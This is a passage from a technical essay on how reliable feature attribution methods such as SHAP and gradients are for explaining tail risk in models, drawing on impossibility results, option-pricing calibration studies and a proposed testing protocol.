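Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the input is compatible with any attribution. For example, if a model has only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the output minus the average output. If the output at the input of interest is 50 and the average is 10, the attribution is +40, whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases from its present value. If a second model is identical near the input but has an average of 90, its attribution is −40.

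Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the model's output is rising or falling. Let sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of a correct answer that the procedure guarantees in the two cases. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

which a coin toss also achieves. The gradient escapes the theorem because it ignores the baseline, and it correctly describes sufficiently small changes.

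The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to infer whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

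Defenders of SHAP can also fairly reply that it was meant to explain how an output differs from the average, not to answer these questions. That doesn't justify how people use it. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

Their remedy is to test the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. If the model's output can't change too quickly as its input changes, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a small effect among ten features with more than 90% probability and no false alarms.

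#### Whether the proof covers tail attributions

The theorem doesn't directly cover Chen's attributions of risk, because they sum to a different total and aren't linear in the model. It also doesn't directly cover tail-averaged SHAP, because that method averages over many inputs, but each value in the average has the weakness the theorem describes.

Two models can still receive the same attribution when their worst cases depend on a feature in opposite ways. Suppose a single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and severity is 0 unless the feature exceeds 0.99. In one model, severity then rises from 90 to 110 as the feature approaches 1. In another, it falls from 110 to 90. The 99% expected shortfall is 100 in both models, and the attribution is also 100 if the baseline output is 0. Someone who wanted to make the worst cases milder could not tell from this number whether to raise or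 lower the feature. They could tell from the average gradient over the tail, which is positive in the first model and negative in the second.

### Tests with a known answer

Attributions are easier to judge when researchers already know how the inputs relate to the output. In *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021) used the Heston model, a well-understood model of option prices in which volatility varies at random. They trained networks to recover its parameters from option data and compared the attributions with the theory's predictions.

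Brigo and colleagues found that Shapley values agreed with financial intuition, while three local methods did not. Bilodeau and colleagues found that local methods sometimes did better, but their task was to predict the effect of small changes to one input, whereas Brigo and colleagues wanted to know which inputs a network relies on overall.

*Shapley-Based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models* (Afzali, Della Corte and Papapantoleon, 2026) repeated the exercise with more networks and a harder version of the model. The inputs form a grid of volatilities for options with different strike prices and expiry dates. In theory, the initial variance mainly affects options that expire soon, and the long-term variance mainly affects later ones. SHAP gave the most weight to early expiries and extreme strike prices, which broadly fits the theory. However, the networks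 received transformed inputs, each a mixture of the original volatilities, so a point on the SHAP map does not correspond to a single volatility. SHAP also replaces input values, which can produce grids that no valid set of option prices could generate.

The second method in the study, νSHAP, gives credit to sets of inputs that are sufficient to preserve a prediction. It counts a set as sufficient unless one of 100 comparison cases has similar values for those inputs and a different prediction. If the transformed inputs are roughly normal and independent, a comparison case has at most a 4% chance of matching on one input and a 0.16% chance of matching on two. Most sets of two or more inputs would therefore count as sufficient because no comparison case matches them. Afzali and colleagues take the spread-out νSHAP maps as a sign that the inputs are redundant, but a shortage of matching cases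 could produce the same pattern.

Retraining gave stronger evidence of redundancy. Afzali and colleagues kept the third of the grid with the earliest expiries, which νSHAP had ranked highest, and trained a new network on it. The average error fell slightly, from 0.00046 to 0.00039. The error for the long-term variance did not change, even though the theory links it to the later expiries they had removed, so financial intuition is an imperfect standard for checking attributions. They compared the reduced grid only with the full one, so another third of the grid might have worked just as well.

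None of these tests covers rare, large errors. On one grid of short expiries, the network with the lowest average parameter error reproduced the volatilities with a median error of 0.18 percentage points but a mean error of 2.40, so it must have failed badly in a few cases. Attribution maps averaged over 50 cases can't explain those failures.

### A test protocol for tails

#### Plant a rare interaction

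The analyst can test an attribution method against a known answer by adding a rare interaction to the model. For example, a wrapper around the finished model could add 100 to severity whenever two chosen features are both in their top 10%. If the features are independent, this happens in 1% of cases. In those cases, the attributions for the two features should rise sharply. Repeating the test with rarer combinations shows how rare an interaction can be before the method misses it.

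The method fails if it ranks the planted features below features that have no effect on the tail, or if it reports a similar interaction when the analyst has planted nothing. It also helps to add a copy of one of the features and have the model ignore the copy. A method that claims to identify causes should give the copy zero attribution. If the analyst plants the interaction in training data instead, the first step is to confirm that the model has learned it.

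#### Intervene on held-out tail cases

In a small sample of tail cases, some features will look important by chance. The analyst should therefore compute the attribution on some of the cases and test it on the rest. In the three-feature model, redrawing $x_2$ from its usual distribution brings 90% of double faults below a threshold of 50, while redrawing $x_1$ brings none below it.

The reverse test reveals interactions between features. Setting $x_2$ to 1 in randomly drawn inputs raises the output above 50 for only 10% of them, but setting both faults to 1 does so for all of them. The attribution has failed if changing high-ranked features affects the output no more than changing low-ranked ones, or if the changes work only on the cases used to compute the attribution. If single changes have no effect, the analyst should also try pairs, because one feature may substitute for another. Success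 that depends on impossible inputs doesn't count as evidence that the attribution is faithful.

#### Compare with other rankings

A tail attribution is worth the extra effort only if it leads to better choices than random selection or an ordinary SHAP ranking. The next table shows how the expected shortfall of the three-feature model, initially 105, changes as the analyst holds features at zero in the order of each ranking.

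| Ranking | After one feature | After two features |
|---|---|---|
| Tail attribution: $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 10 | 10 |
| Mean absolute SHAP: $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 100 | 0 |
| Average of all six orders | 40 | 3.3 |

The tail attribution is clearly the best guide for someone who can fix one feature, and mean absolute SHAP is worse than choosing at random. After two repairs, the tail attribution comes last, because repairing the second fault achieves nothing once the first is gone. The comparison should therefore use the number of features that someone can fix, and the analyst should recompute the ranking after each repair. A tail attribution that doesn't beat the other rankings by more than the sampling error adds nothing useful.

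#### Re-estimate the risk after a repair

The last test is to make the repair, draw new cases and estimate the tail risk again. Rerunning only the old tail cases exaggerates the benefit. If the analyst repairs $x_2$, the average severity of the old worst 1% falls from 105 to 5, but the new expected shortfall is 10 because other cases now make up the worst 1%.

A much smaller improvement than expected suggests that the attribution missed a route to failure. Suppose the model also has the earlier feature $x_4$, which adds 100 in 0.5% of cases, but the analyst overlooked it and expects the repair to lower expected shortfall from 105 to 10. With enough new cases, the estimates are about 108 before the repair and 57.5 after it. Half of the new tail is failures through $x_4$ and half is ordinary outputs of 10, so the new tail needs its own attribution.
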